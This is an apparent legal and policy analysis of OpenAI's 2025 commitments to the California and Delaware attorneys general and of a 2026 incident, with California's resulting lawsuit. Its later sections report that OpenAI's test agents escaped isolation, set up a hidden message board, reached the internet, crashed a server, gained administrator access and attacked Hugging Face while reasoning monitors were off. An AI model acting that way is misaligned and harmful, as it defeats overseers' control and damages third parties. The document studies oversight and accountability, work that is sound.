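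Rhode Island's experience suggests that the shortage of capital has causes beyond limits on private equity. Those limits did not apply to Centurion, a nonprofit, and it still could not attract investors. Providence Business News' *Neronha grants fourth revision to Roger Williams, Fatima hospital deal* reported that Neronha eased his terms several times. The hospitals were losing roughly $45 million a year, according to Providence Business News, and losses that large would worry a lender under any rules.

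The Rhode Island General Assembly has also considered a bill, *An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (2026), that would require private equity companies and real estate investment trusts to deposit a bond with the health department when they invest in health care providers. The bill would extend the idea behind Neronha's 2021 escrow fund to deals across the state. A bond would raise the cost of investing, so some buyers would pay less or stay away, but the state would have cash if a buyer failed. The bill had not moved beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee by May 2026, according to FastDemocracy.

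## OpenAI's 2025 commitments: what the two attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI changed its corporate form in October 2025 after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. In return, it made about twenty commitments on safety and nonprofit control. Unlike most of the hospital charities, which sold their business and had little say afterwards, OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors. Because the nonprofit controls the business, the attorneys general can enforce the commitments using their ordinary authority over charities.

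The commitments have no expiry date. But California's agreement contains no penalty, monitor or specified remedy, and it leaves most decisions to a nonprofit board, nearly all of whose members also sit on the company's board.

### The restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and capped investors' returns. It later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that idea in 2025 after both attorneys general intervened. The final plan removed the caps and turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake,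 then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold in 15 years, according to the newsletter Obsolete. It also holds the Class N stock, which lets it appoint the PBC's directors.

### Whom the promises bind

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). The MOU is between Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, and applies only to them. The PBC is not a party, yet many of the MOU's 28 paragraphs describe what it will do, such as publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

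If the PBC broke one of those promises, Bonta would probably have to sue the nonprofit and argue that it had agreed to make the PBC comply. A court could then order the nonprofit to use its powers, for example by replacing PBC directors who refused. This is slower than suing the PBC directly, but Bonta has an agreement with the body that controls the PBC, whereas Massachusetts had no guarantee from Cerberus, the firm that controlled Steward.

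The paragraphs appear to be promises, because they follow the words "It is therefore agreed". OpenAI could argue that they aren't, since the MOU calls them "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact, but that argument looks weak. The label may even help Bonta, because his decision not to object depended on the representations being accurate. If one was false, he could try to reopen that decision.

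Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained as a condition. They largely match California's, but her legal position is different because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law defines its directors' duties, and Jennings represents its beneficiaries, "all of humanity". She could sue directors who neglected the mission even if a court decided that her statement was not a contract.

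Bonta's authority over a Delaware nonprofit is easier to contest. OpenAI's letter to him that May referred to a dispute with critics over the scope of his office's powers and whether California or Delaware law applies (OpenAI, 2025). The MOU settles part of this, because OpenAI accepted that the Superior Court in San Francisco will resolve disputes under it. But the MOU doesn't specify which state's law governs it, and it measures the nonprofit directors' duties by Delaware law.

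### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit's board. A board resolution of September 2024 gave it the job of overseeing safety and security in how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The MOU adds to this in three ways:

- The PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
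- The SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The MOU bars the SSC's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, from the PBC's board, but the other SSC members can sit on it. Kolter can attend all the board's meetings and must receive the information that its directors regularly receive. CharterCARE's directors in Rhode Island had no comparable access, and some never saw the parent company's accounts.

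The strength of the approval right is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published the contract. The MOU requires the right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring but does not describe that practice. In a dispute, the judge would need evidence of how the SSC worked before October 2025, much as the North Carolina court needs evidence of what Mission Hospital and HCA meant in 2018.

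The MOU also does not define "safety and security." The power to halt a model concerns its release, so for a model still in training or testing, the SSC would have to rely mainly on the approval right, which also covers development, or on its general power to require safety measures. This matters because the models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

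If the PBC ignored the SSC, the nonprofit could sue it under their contract. Bonta must promptly receive a copy of the contract and any material amendment, but the MOU does not entitle him to enforce the contract. The purchase agreement for Crozer in Pennsylvania expressly let a foundation that had not signed it seek injunctions. A similar clause here would let the attorney general sue the PBC directly.

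The mission-only rule would be difficult to enforce because it concerns directors' reasons. Suppose they release a model after brief testing and record in the minutes that earlier access will help doctors. That reason fits the mission of benefiting humanity, so Bonta would need emails or testimony to show that they were really thinking about revenue. The rule is probably more useful as protection for a cautious director. If shareholders complain that a delay cost them money, the director can reply that the charter prohibited considering their financial interests.

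### Consent and notice

The only step in the MOU that needs Bonta's consent is ending the MOU itself. For other changes, he receives notice at most:

| Change | Nonprofit's role | What Bonta receives |
|---|---|---|
| New mission for the PBC | Must approve | 21 days' notice |
| Charter change that materially weakens the Class N shares | Must approve if it harms them disproportionately | 21 days' notice |
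| Change of control of the PBC | Must approve a merger or sale that the charter treats as a liquidation | 21 days' notice |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Must give notice before consenting | 21 days' notice |
| Sale of the PBC's material assets | Must approve | Nothing, unless control changes |
| New governance guidelines for the PBC | Must approve | Nothing |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | Decides | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
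| Material amendment to the SSC contract | Is a party to it | A prompt copy |
| Ending the MOU | Must consent in writing | A veto |

Bonta can refuse a hospital conversion, but under the MOU he can stop a change only by persuading a judge, and he has 21 days for review instead of the 90 he has for a hospital conversion. He has some protection against a rushed review, because the 21 days do not begin if the notice omits material facts, and the nonprofit must pay for the experts he hires. The paragraph on costs refers to the attorney general "making the determination", but nothing in the MOU gives an unfavourable determination any effect.

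The commitment to stay in California is weaker than California Attorney General Bonta's description of it. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". In the MOU, the commitment is subject to the boards' legal duties and to the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. The notice paragraph also allows for the possibility that OpenAI might leave.

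### No stated remedy

The MOU has no shortfall payment like HCA's, no escrow like Prospect's in Rhode Island, and no concession like Steward's that money would be an inadequate remedy. Because it is not a court order, Bonta could not start enforcement with a contempt motion.

He could still ask the San Francisco court for an injunction or specific performance. Damages would be of little use, since it is hard to put a dollar value on a missing report or an understaffed committee. A judge could readily order OpenAI to publish the report or fill a board seat, but would find it much harder to order the SSC to exercise good judgment, or to decide whether OpenAI has done enough to meet its commitment to "mitigate risks to teens and others".

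The MOU does not appoint a monitor either. The nonprofit pays for Bonta's experts only when they review a change that requires 21 days' notice, so his office must fund any routine checks itself. For regular information, the office relies on meetings, for which senior PBC staff must be available every quarter and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its safeguards and its models' alignment. These assessors could find problems that quarterly meetings would miss, but the MOU does not require OpenAI to keep them.

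Bonta also has powers that don't depend on the MOU, which reserves all his rights. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, seeks civil penalties under the state's unfair-competition law.

The MOU's main advantage over the hospital conditions is that it has no expiry date, so OpenAI cannot wait five or ten years for its commitments to end, as Steward could with most of its promises. But a later attorney general could agree to end the MOU without the public notice that California requires when a hospital asks to change its conditions.

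### Giving up the Class N stock

The nonprofit keeps its control only while it holds the Class N stock, which its own board may decide to give up. If the board did so, the nonprofit would lose its guaranteed power over the PBC's directors and its right to approve the changes in the table.

Bonta might lose his notice rights too, because the nonprofit must notify him before consenting to a change, and the PBC would no longer need that consent. The PBC could then try to remove the mission-only rule from its charter. Bonta could argue that this broke the MOU, but the nonprofit he would be suing could no longer prevent the change.

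Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, so Bonta should get 21 days' notice. He and Jennings could also argue that the nonprofit's directors were breaching their duties by surrendering something so valuable. The directors would have to explain how losing control of the company served the mission. This is the attorneys general's best case, and it rests more on charity law than on the MOU.

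### After a public offering

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a stock market listing "the most likely path" on the day the restructuring closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In June 2026, OpenAI filed paperwork for an offering, and it now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

The MOU doesn't mention a public offering. Selling shares to the public would not in itself end the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit must approve most new kinds of stock that can vote on directors. Bonta would receive notice only if the offering also involved one of the four changes that require notice. The MOU gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors but does not use that word for removing them. Other shareholders might therefore also be able to remove directors, although the nonprofit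 would choose the replacements. This difference in wording could matter more after a listing.

If OpenAI listed its shares, their daily price would also reflect the SSC's decisions. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the SSC halted a release and the shares fell by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025. The conversion foundation in Kansas City did not have this conflict because it received cash, so it could sue HCA without reducing its own wealth.

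### The first year

The most detailed account of OpenAI's compliance comes from critics. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, assessed twenty commitments in early September 2026. It rated five as compliant and eight as presumed compliant, often because little or nothing about them was public. It considered three potentially noncompliant, over the mission-only rule, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors, but did not claim to have proved a breach. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which other critics published in October, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

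OpenAI does not appear to have published its own assessment of each commitment. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said when the restructuring closed that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". OpenAI told Bonta in its May 2025 letter, before it signed the MOU, that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

Within a year of its restructuring, OpenAI had to have at least one "current" nonprofit director besides Kolter who served only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board on 9 September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts his appointment as meeting the requirement.

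Christiano qualifies if "current" means serving as a director at the deadline, but the word could also mean serving when the parties signed the MOU. In that case he does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. Delaware's summary omits the word and requires only two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. A judge would probably accept Christiano, because he serves the purpose of the clause at least as well as a director who had spent a year on both boards.

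Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also serve on the PBC's board. When the PBC needs the nonprofit's approval, most of the directors deciding may have already voted for the same proposal as PBC directors. Kolter and Christiano, the other two directors, can object but cannot outvote the nine. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

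The PBC also needs a majority of independent directors. Under the MOU, employees and managers cannot count as independent, but the PBC's own board decides whether any other relationship compromises a director's independence. Altman was the only employee or manager on the board in September 2026, so OpenAI can meet the requirement even though Not For Private Gain found commercial ties among six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time.

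One argument for shared directors is that they know the business well, and another is that two boards with different members might deadlock. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the nonprofit directors' legal duty to the mission partly offsets the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce that duty. But the duty helps only if the attorneys general learn how the directors reached their decisions.

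**Staff for the SSC.** Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive that September. The MOU requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The *OpenAI Report Card* slightly overstates this by treating the MOU as requiring proper staffing for the SSC. If the SSC lacks staff, the nonprofit may not have asked for them.

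Taylor and Kolter testified about the nonprofit's role in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC "ensures safety". Kolter said the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data and had met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence that the SSC uses its powers, but it doesn't show whether those delays came before or after the restructuring, or whether the SSC has ever insisted on a delay that OpenAI's managers opposed.

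OpenAI and the attorneys general have not disclosed how often they meet or what they discuss, and the MOU does not require them to. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission "at least annually". It had not published one by early September 2026, and none had come to light by early December. The natural reading is that the first report was due by late October. But the MOU gives no date, and OpenAI could reply that a report on a full year has to come after the year ends. Bonta could resolve this with a letter setting a deadline.

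Two groups of critics disagree about whether OpenAI changed its mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses it of dropping "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain found no change since then. The MOU protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording on a website or in a tax filing would not by itself breach the MOU.

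### Who else could sue

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026 (KUCB, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

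The ruling was about time limits, which were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or broken the MOU, which Musk had not signed and which did not exist when he sued.

The case shows how hard it is for an outsider to sue in time. Musk said he understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, and OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier. A donor who wants to challenge the 2025 restructuring has the same problem, because the SSC contract and the board's deliberations are private. If the three-year limit ran from the closing, the donor would have until about October 2028. The donor would also need standing and a judge willing to overturn a deal that two attorneys general had accepted.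 Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that Gonzalez Rogers had called Musk's earlier request to stop the conversion "extraordinary and rarely granted".

Shareholders may find it easier to sue if OpenAI goes public. Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets shareholders with at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation's shares challenge how its directors balance profit against its public purpose. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round, 2 percent would be worth $25 billion. A listing would open such suits to many more investors, including some who care about safety and others who want faster releases. A court would still have to decide whether the section covers the mission-only rule, under which directors must not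 balance at all.

The nonprofit is the obvious party to enforce the SSC contract, but nine of its eleven directors would be authorising a lawsuit against a company they also direct. The MOU gives Kolter and Christiano no right to sue on their own if the others refuse. Ben & Jerry's directors had a similar problem when a judge held that they could not sue on the company's behalf. A clause letting the SSC's chair report a refusal to both attorneys general, with the documents, would at least put the dispute before officials who clearly have the power to sue.

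## OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach: the first test of the commitments

In July 2026, nine months after OpenAI's restructuring, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on models that OpenAI was still testing, and the company had missed or misjudged signs of trouble since May. California and Delaware, the two states that had let the restructuring go ahead, both investigated. On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC under general laws on business practices and public nuisance. It did not sue for breach of the MOU.

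### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised the company's own technical report of 26 August. The dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and from Not For Private Gain, except those for the days after the attack, which come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

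| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from each other began using an improvised internal message board | A team noticed it that month but did not understand its significance |
| Late May | A team saw agents reaching the open internet from their test environment | Testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
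| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board |
| 7 July | Agents found another way to communicate at about this time | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| Weekend of 11 July | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face without realising whose agents they were |
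| 20 July | Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already revoked the credentials OpenAI was asking about | OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible |

Some of these signs look clearer in hindsight, and different teams may each have known about only some of them. OpenAI's decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then it had seen agents reach the internet and had lost a server to them, yet it restarted within three days. It has acknowledged that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these evaluations.

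### What the Safety and Security Committee did

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is still Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. His testimony is in the trial transcript for 12 May 2026, the day the agents began using their message board, so it isn't evidence of how the SSC handled anything in the table.

Kolter's examples also concerned models being prepared for release, but the breach happened during testing. To stop the evaluations, the SSC would have had to use its broader powers over safety, which it can use only if someone tells it that a decision is needed.

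When OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, it said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI (2026) used the phrase in its first announcement). A spokesperson repeated this three days later, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the announcement concerned the review after the attack. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, looked for evidence of what the committee did before it and found none. As of September 2026, the following was not public:

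- whether anyone told the SSC in May or June that agents had escaped their test environment;
- whether the SSC had a say in resuming the evaluations on 7 July;
- what the SSC required of OpenAI after the breach.

If the SSC knew about the earlier escapes and let testing continue, it misjudged the risk or did not use its powers, and it would also have been overseeing a review of its own conduct. If it didn't know, OpenAI's managers were making safety decisions that the SSC's approval right was supposed to cover. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, but described their task as assessing the models' behavior, which does not include the committee's conduct.

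A reporting rule would help more than a wider veto. The SSC's contract with the PBC could require managers to tell Kolter within 24 hours whenever an agent leaves its test environment, and to keep that evaluation stopped until the committee agrees to resume it. Under that rule, Kolter would have heard about the problem in late May, about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has not published the contract, so it may already contain a similar rule. But the committee would need staff to make the rule work, because OpenAI later told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the SSC's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own.

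OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, doesn't mention the SSC's power to require safety measures. The framework dates from April 2025, before the MOU, and OpenAI had not updated it by early September 2026. An employee who consulted it in June would not have learned that the committee could order a stop.

OpenAI slowed down after the breach. On 18 August it said that many training and evaluation jobs for its next major model, Astra, would stay paused until they met stricter security standards, and it restarted its largest training run ten days later. There appears to be no public record of whether the SSC asked for the pause or approved the restart. This would be useful to know, because commercial pressure and caution are likely to conflict when a company decides whether to restart a large training run after an accident.

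### From subpoenas to a lawsuit

States without any conversion agreement could investigate too. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records under the state's deceptive trade practices law (section 8-19-9 of its code). The order covered the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Detrow and Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the states also told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry.

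California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September and followed it with an investigative subpoena, a court-enforceable demand for documents and answers. His press release, posted on 2 October, says he served the subpoena "yesterday", while the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates it to September. He probably served it on 30 September and announced it the next day.

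California Attorney General Bonta sued less than seven weeks later. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. He alleges that it sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times, according to Detrow and Myrow.

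Both accounts could be true, because a company can give several briefings without handing over its internal records. Either way, the dispute reflects badly on the MOU, which already entitled Bonta's office to meet senior PBC staff every quarter. He still needed a subpoena to ask about the most serious incident of the year, and then complained that the subpoena had not worked either. North Carolina's monitor had similar trouble getting records from HCA, under an agreement that, unlike the MOU, set a yearly timetable for reports.

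### California's two claims

The 31-page complaint names the Foundation, the PBC and 100 unidentified defendants whom the state could add later. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first state lawsuit specifically about the cyberattacks. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot does to users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

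The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta's two main accusations under this law are that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

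To show that OpenAI made misleading statements, Bonta can compare what it told the public with what it later admitted. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, and OpenAI has since conceded that its reasoning monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach. One of its public statements, a March 2026 post, described how it monitors its internal coding agents. OpenAI could answer that this post made no promise about cyber evaluations, so the exact wording of each statement will matter a lot.

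The second claim is public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim looks harder than the first, because OpenAI could argue that the attack is over and that future attacks on hospitals or power grids are speculation. Bonta's best answer is that the breach was part of a pattern. The complaint cites other intrusions, including one into a foreign government's databases of health information, and alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

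Bonta has slightly overstated that pattern. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but OpenAI's figure counts the times it lost control of an agent during testing. As IBTimes UK points out, these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the complaint objects that OpenAI won't supply the details needed to judge how serious they were.

### What California could win

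Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits made from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the injunctions would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

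The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 losses of control is one violation by both defendants, the penalties come to $400,000.
- If the court counts one violation for each of a million people who were misled, they come to $2.5 billion per defendant.

The first sum would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The second would be substantial, but OpenAI would argue that most users never read its statements about testing. Any penalty on the Foundation would also come out of charitable assets, which Bonta is supposed to protect.

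Disgorgement is hard to calculate because OpenAI had not yet released at least one of the models involved. Bonta would need to show how much OpenAI saved or earned by testing an unreleased model with weak safeguards. One starting point might be the cost of the monitoring OpenAI left out.

The injunction could therefore matter most. Unlike the MOU, it would be a court order, so Bonta could ask the judge to hold OpenAI in contempt for disobeying it. For that to work, the order would have to be precise. An inspector could check from the logs whether OpenAI had obeyed an order to "run the reasoning monitors on every cyber evaluation", but an order to "maintain a secure testing environment" would probably lead to the kind of argument over wording that has occupied the North Carolina court since 2023.

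Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery in the case, when each side must give the other its relevant documents, might also produce a fuller account of what happened. Because the Foundation is a defendant, Bonta can ask for the SSC's minutes and emails, although OpenAI may withhold legal advice. Those records could show what the committee knew.

The public might still never see them, because the parties could settle first. Bonta has a reason to settle because a settlement entered as a court judgment could give him an outside monitor, deadlines for incident reports and the possibility of contempt, none of which he has under the MOU. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, so it also has a reason to end the case before investors read its internal emails in court.

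### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that California seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the big AI developers had found. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he said that since the breach the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. In September it had also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, under which it would lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

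Pusateri is right that other companies have had the same problem. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems. It considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together and because staff had noticed the trouble early. The comparison may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, since a judge may hesitate to call its testing unreasonable if careful competitors make similar mistakes. But it could hurt OpenAI on whether the attack was foreseeable, because if every major laboratory had identified the danger, OpenAI can hardly claim to have been surprised.

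OpenAI also deserves some credit for openness, since much of the evidence that it missed warnings comes from a report it chose to publish. A company that expects an attorney general to quote such a report in a complaint may publish less next time, which would be a real drawback of the lawsuit. But the report did not give Bonta the details of the other incidents, and a company cannot expect to choose which of its failures a regulator examines.

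The allegations are unproven. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but no ruling in the case was publicly known by early December.

### Why the complaint leaves out the MOU

The complaint's caption cites section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, on unfair competition, and section 3494 of its Civil Code, on public nuisance. Neither section concerns charities. The introduction names the Foundation as a defendant but does not mention the MOU, the SSC or OpenAI's charitable mission, and news reports describe only the two claims. Charity law could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under section 17200. Bonta could also ask to amend the complaint.

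He has relied on sale conditions and a general business law together before, in his lawsuit over Seton Medical Center. In that case he had three things he lacks against OpenAI: a written list of services, an emergency department that had visibly closed, and a statute entitling him to specific performance.

The general statutes avoid most of the MOU's difficulties. They apply directly to the PBC, which did not sign the MOU, and they carry penalties. Bonta can enforce them without proving a breach of contract or settling whether Delaware or California law governs the nonprofit. They also cover testing, where the SSC's powers are least clear. To prove that OpenAI misled the public, he can use its published statements, while a claim about the SSC would depend on records he hasn't seen.

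This was foreseeable before the MOU existed. In September 2025, while still reviewing the restructuring, Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that antitrust, consumer protection and criminal law all applied to OpenAI (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). He could have brought the same two claims without negotiating any commitments, and he could bring them against a competitor that had never been a charity.

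A newer California law, SB 53, seems to fit the facts better. It lets the state penalise a large AI developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published safety framework. A single maximum penalty would be two and a half times the $400,000 calculated above. But Not For Private Gain found that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 largely covers models it deploys outside the company. The framework may therefore not cover a failure in internal testing.

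A serious disadvantage of the general statutes is that they don't address who inside OpenAI should have stopped the evaluations. A court can use them to punish the company for misleading people and to make it test more safely. But even if Bonta wins everything he has asked for, the SSC could still have no staff and learn of another escape through news reports. An injunction could address the committee's weakness only if he asked for that and persuaded the judge that the weakness contributed to the danger.

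### What a claim on the commitments would have to prove

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted Bonta to use the MOU even before the breach. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the MOU provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. The breach gives that request more force, but he would have to connect it to a particular promise. These are the likeliest candidates:

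| Commitment | What Bonta would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC has an effective approval right over safety and security actions | Managers took a decision that needed approval, such as resuming on 7 July, without asking, or the right did not work in practice | The contract defining the right is not public |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Directors themselves took a safety decision and weighed shareholders' interests | Staff seem to have taken the decisions of 27 June and 7 July |
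| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The nonprofit needed more help to oversee testing and did not get it | The nonprofit may never have asked |
| OpenAI continues to mitigate risks to "teens and others" | "Others" includes the victims of cyberattacks, and OpenAI did too little to protect them | The promise sets no standard |

The approval right is the most promising of these. A committee can't approve or refuse something it has never heard of, so evidence that managers kept the SSC uninformed would suggest that the right was not "effective", in the MOU's word. OpenAI would reply that the right covers major decisions, such as launching a model, and that nobody expects part-time directors to approve every restart of a test. That argument is sensible in general but weaker for a restart that followed an escape and a crash.

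Not For Private Gain said the breach potentially put OpenAI out of compliance with the mission-only rule, but the evidence so far points more to carelessness than to greed. The rule governs what directors may consider, so an engineer who misjudges an alert does not break it, even if the consequences are severe. To show a violation, Bonta would need evidence of something like a board discussion in which directors accepted weaker testing to launch a model sooner. His complaint alleges a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If discovery produces evidence of that at board level, it could also support a claim under the MOU.

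Even then, he would be suing the nonprofit, not the PBC, and would need to ask for an order with a practical effect, such as one to appoint staff for the SSC or give it every incident report.

### Delaware's investigation

Delaware's Department of Justice has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026). It is unclear which law the department relied on. If it used consumer protection law, as Alabama did, the investigation will probably cover much the same ground as Bonta's. If it used Attorney General Kathy Jennings's authority over Delaware charities, it could focus on the nonprofit's directors and what they knew.

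Jennings is better placed than Bonta to pursue the directors of a Delaware nonprofit, but the standard is demanding. Directors are generally liable for poor oversight only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they knowingly ignored warnings. Because the SSC exists, it would be hard to prove that they made no such effort, unless nobody was required to report escapes to it. Whether they knowingly ignored warnings depends on what Kolter and his colleagues heard between 12 May and the attack.

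She could use what she finds without seeking damages from the directors. Her Statement of No Objection depended on the nonprofit keeping real oversight of safety, so evidence that the SSC was uninformed would give her grounds to demand a reporting rule and dedicated staff. By early December, no lawsuit, settlement or published finding from Delaware had come to light.
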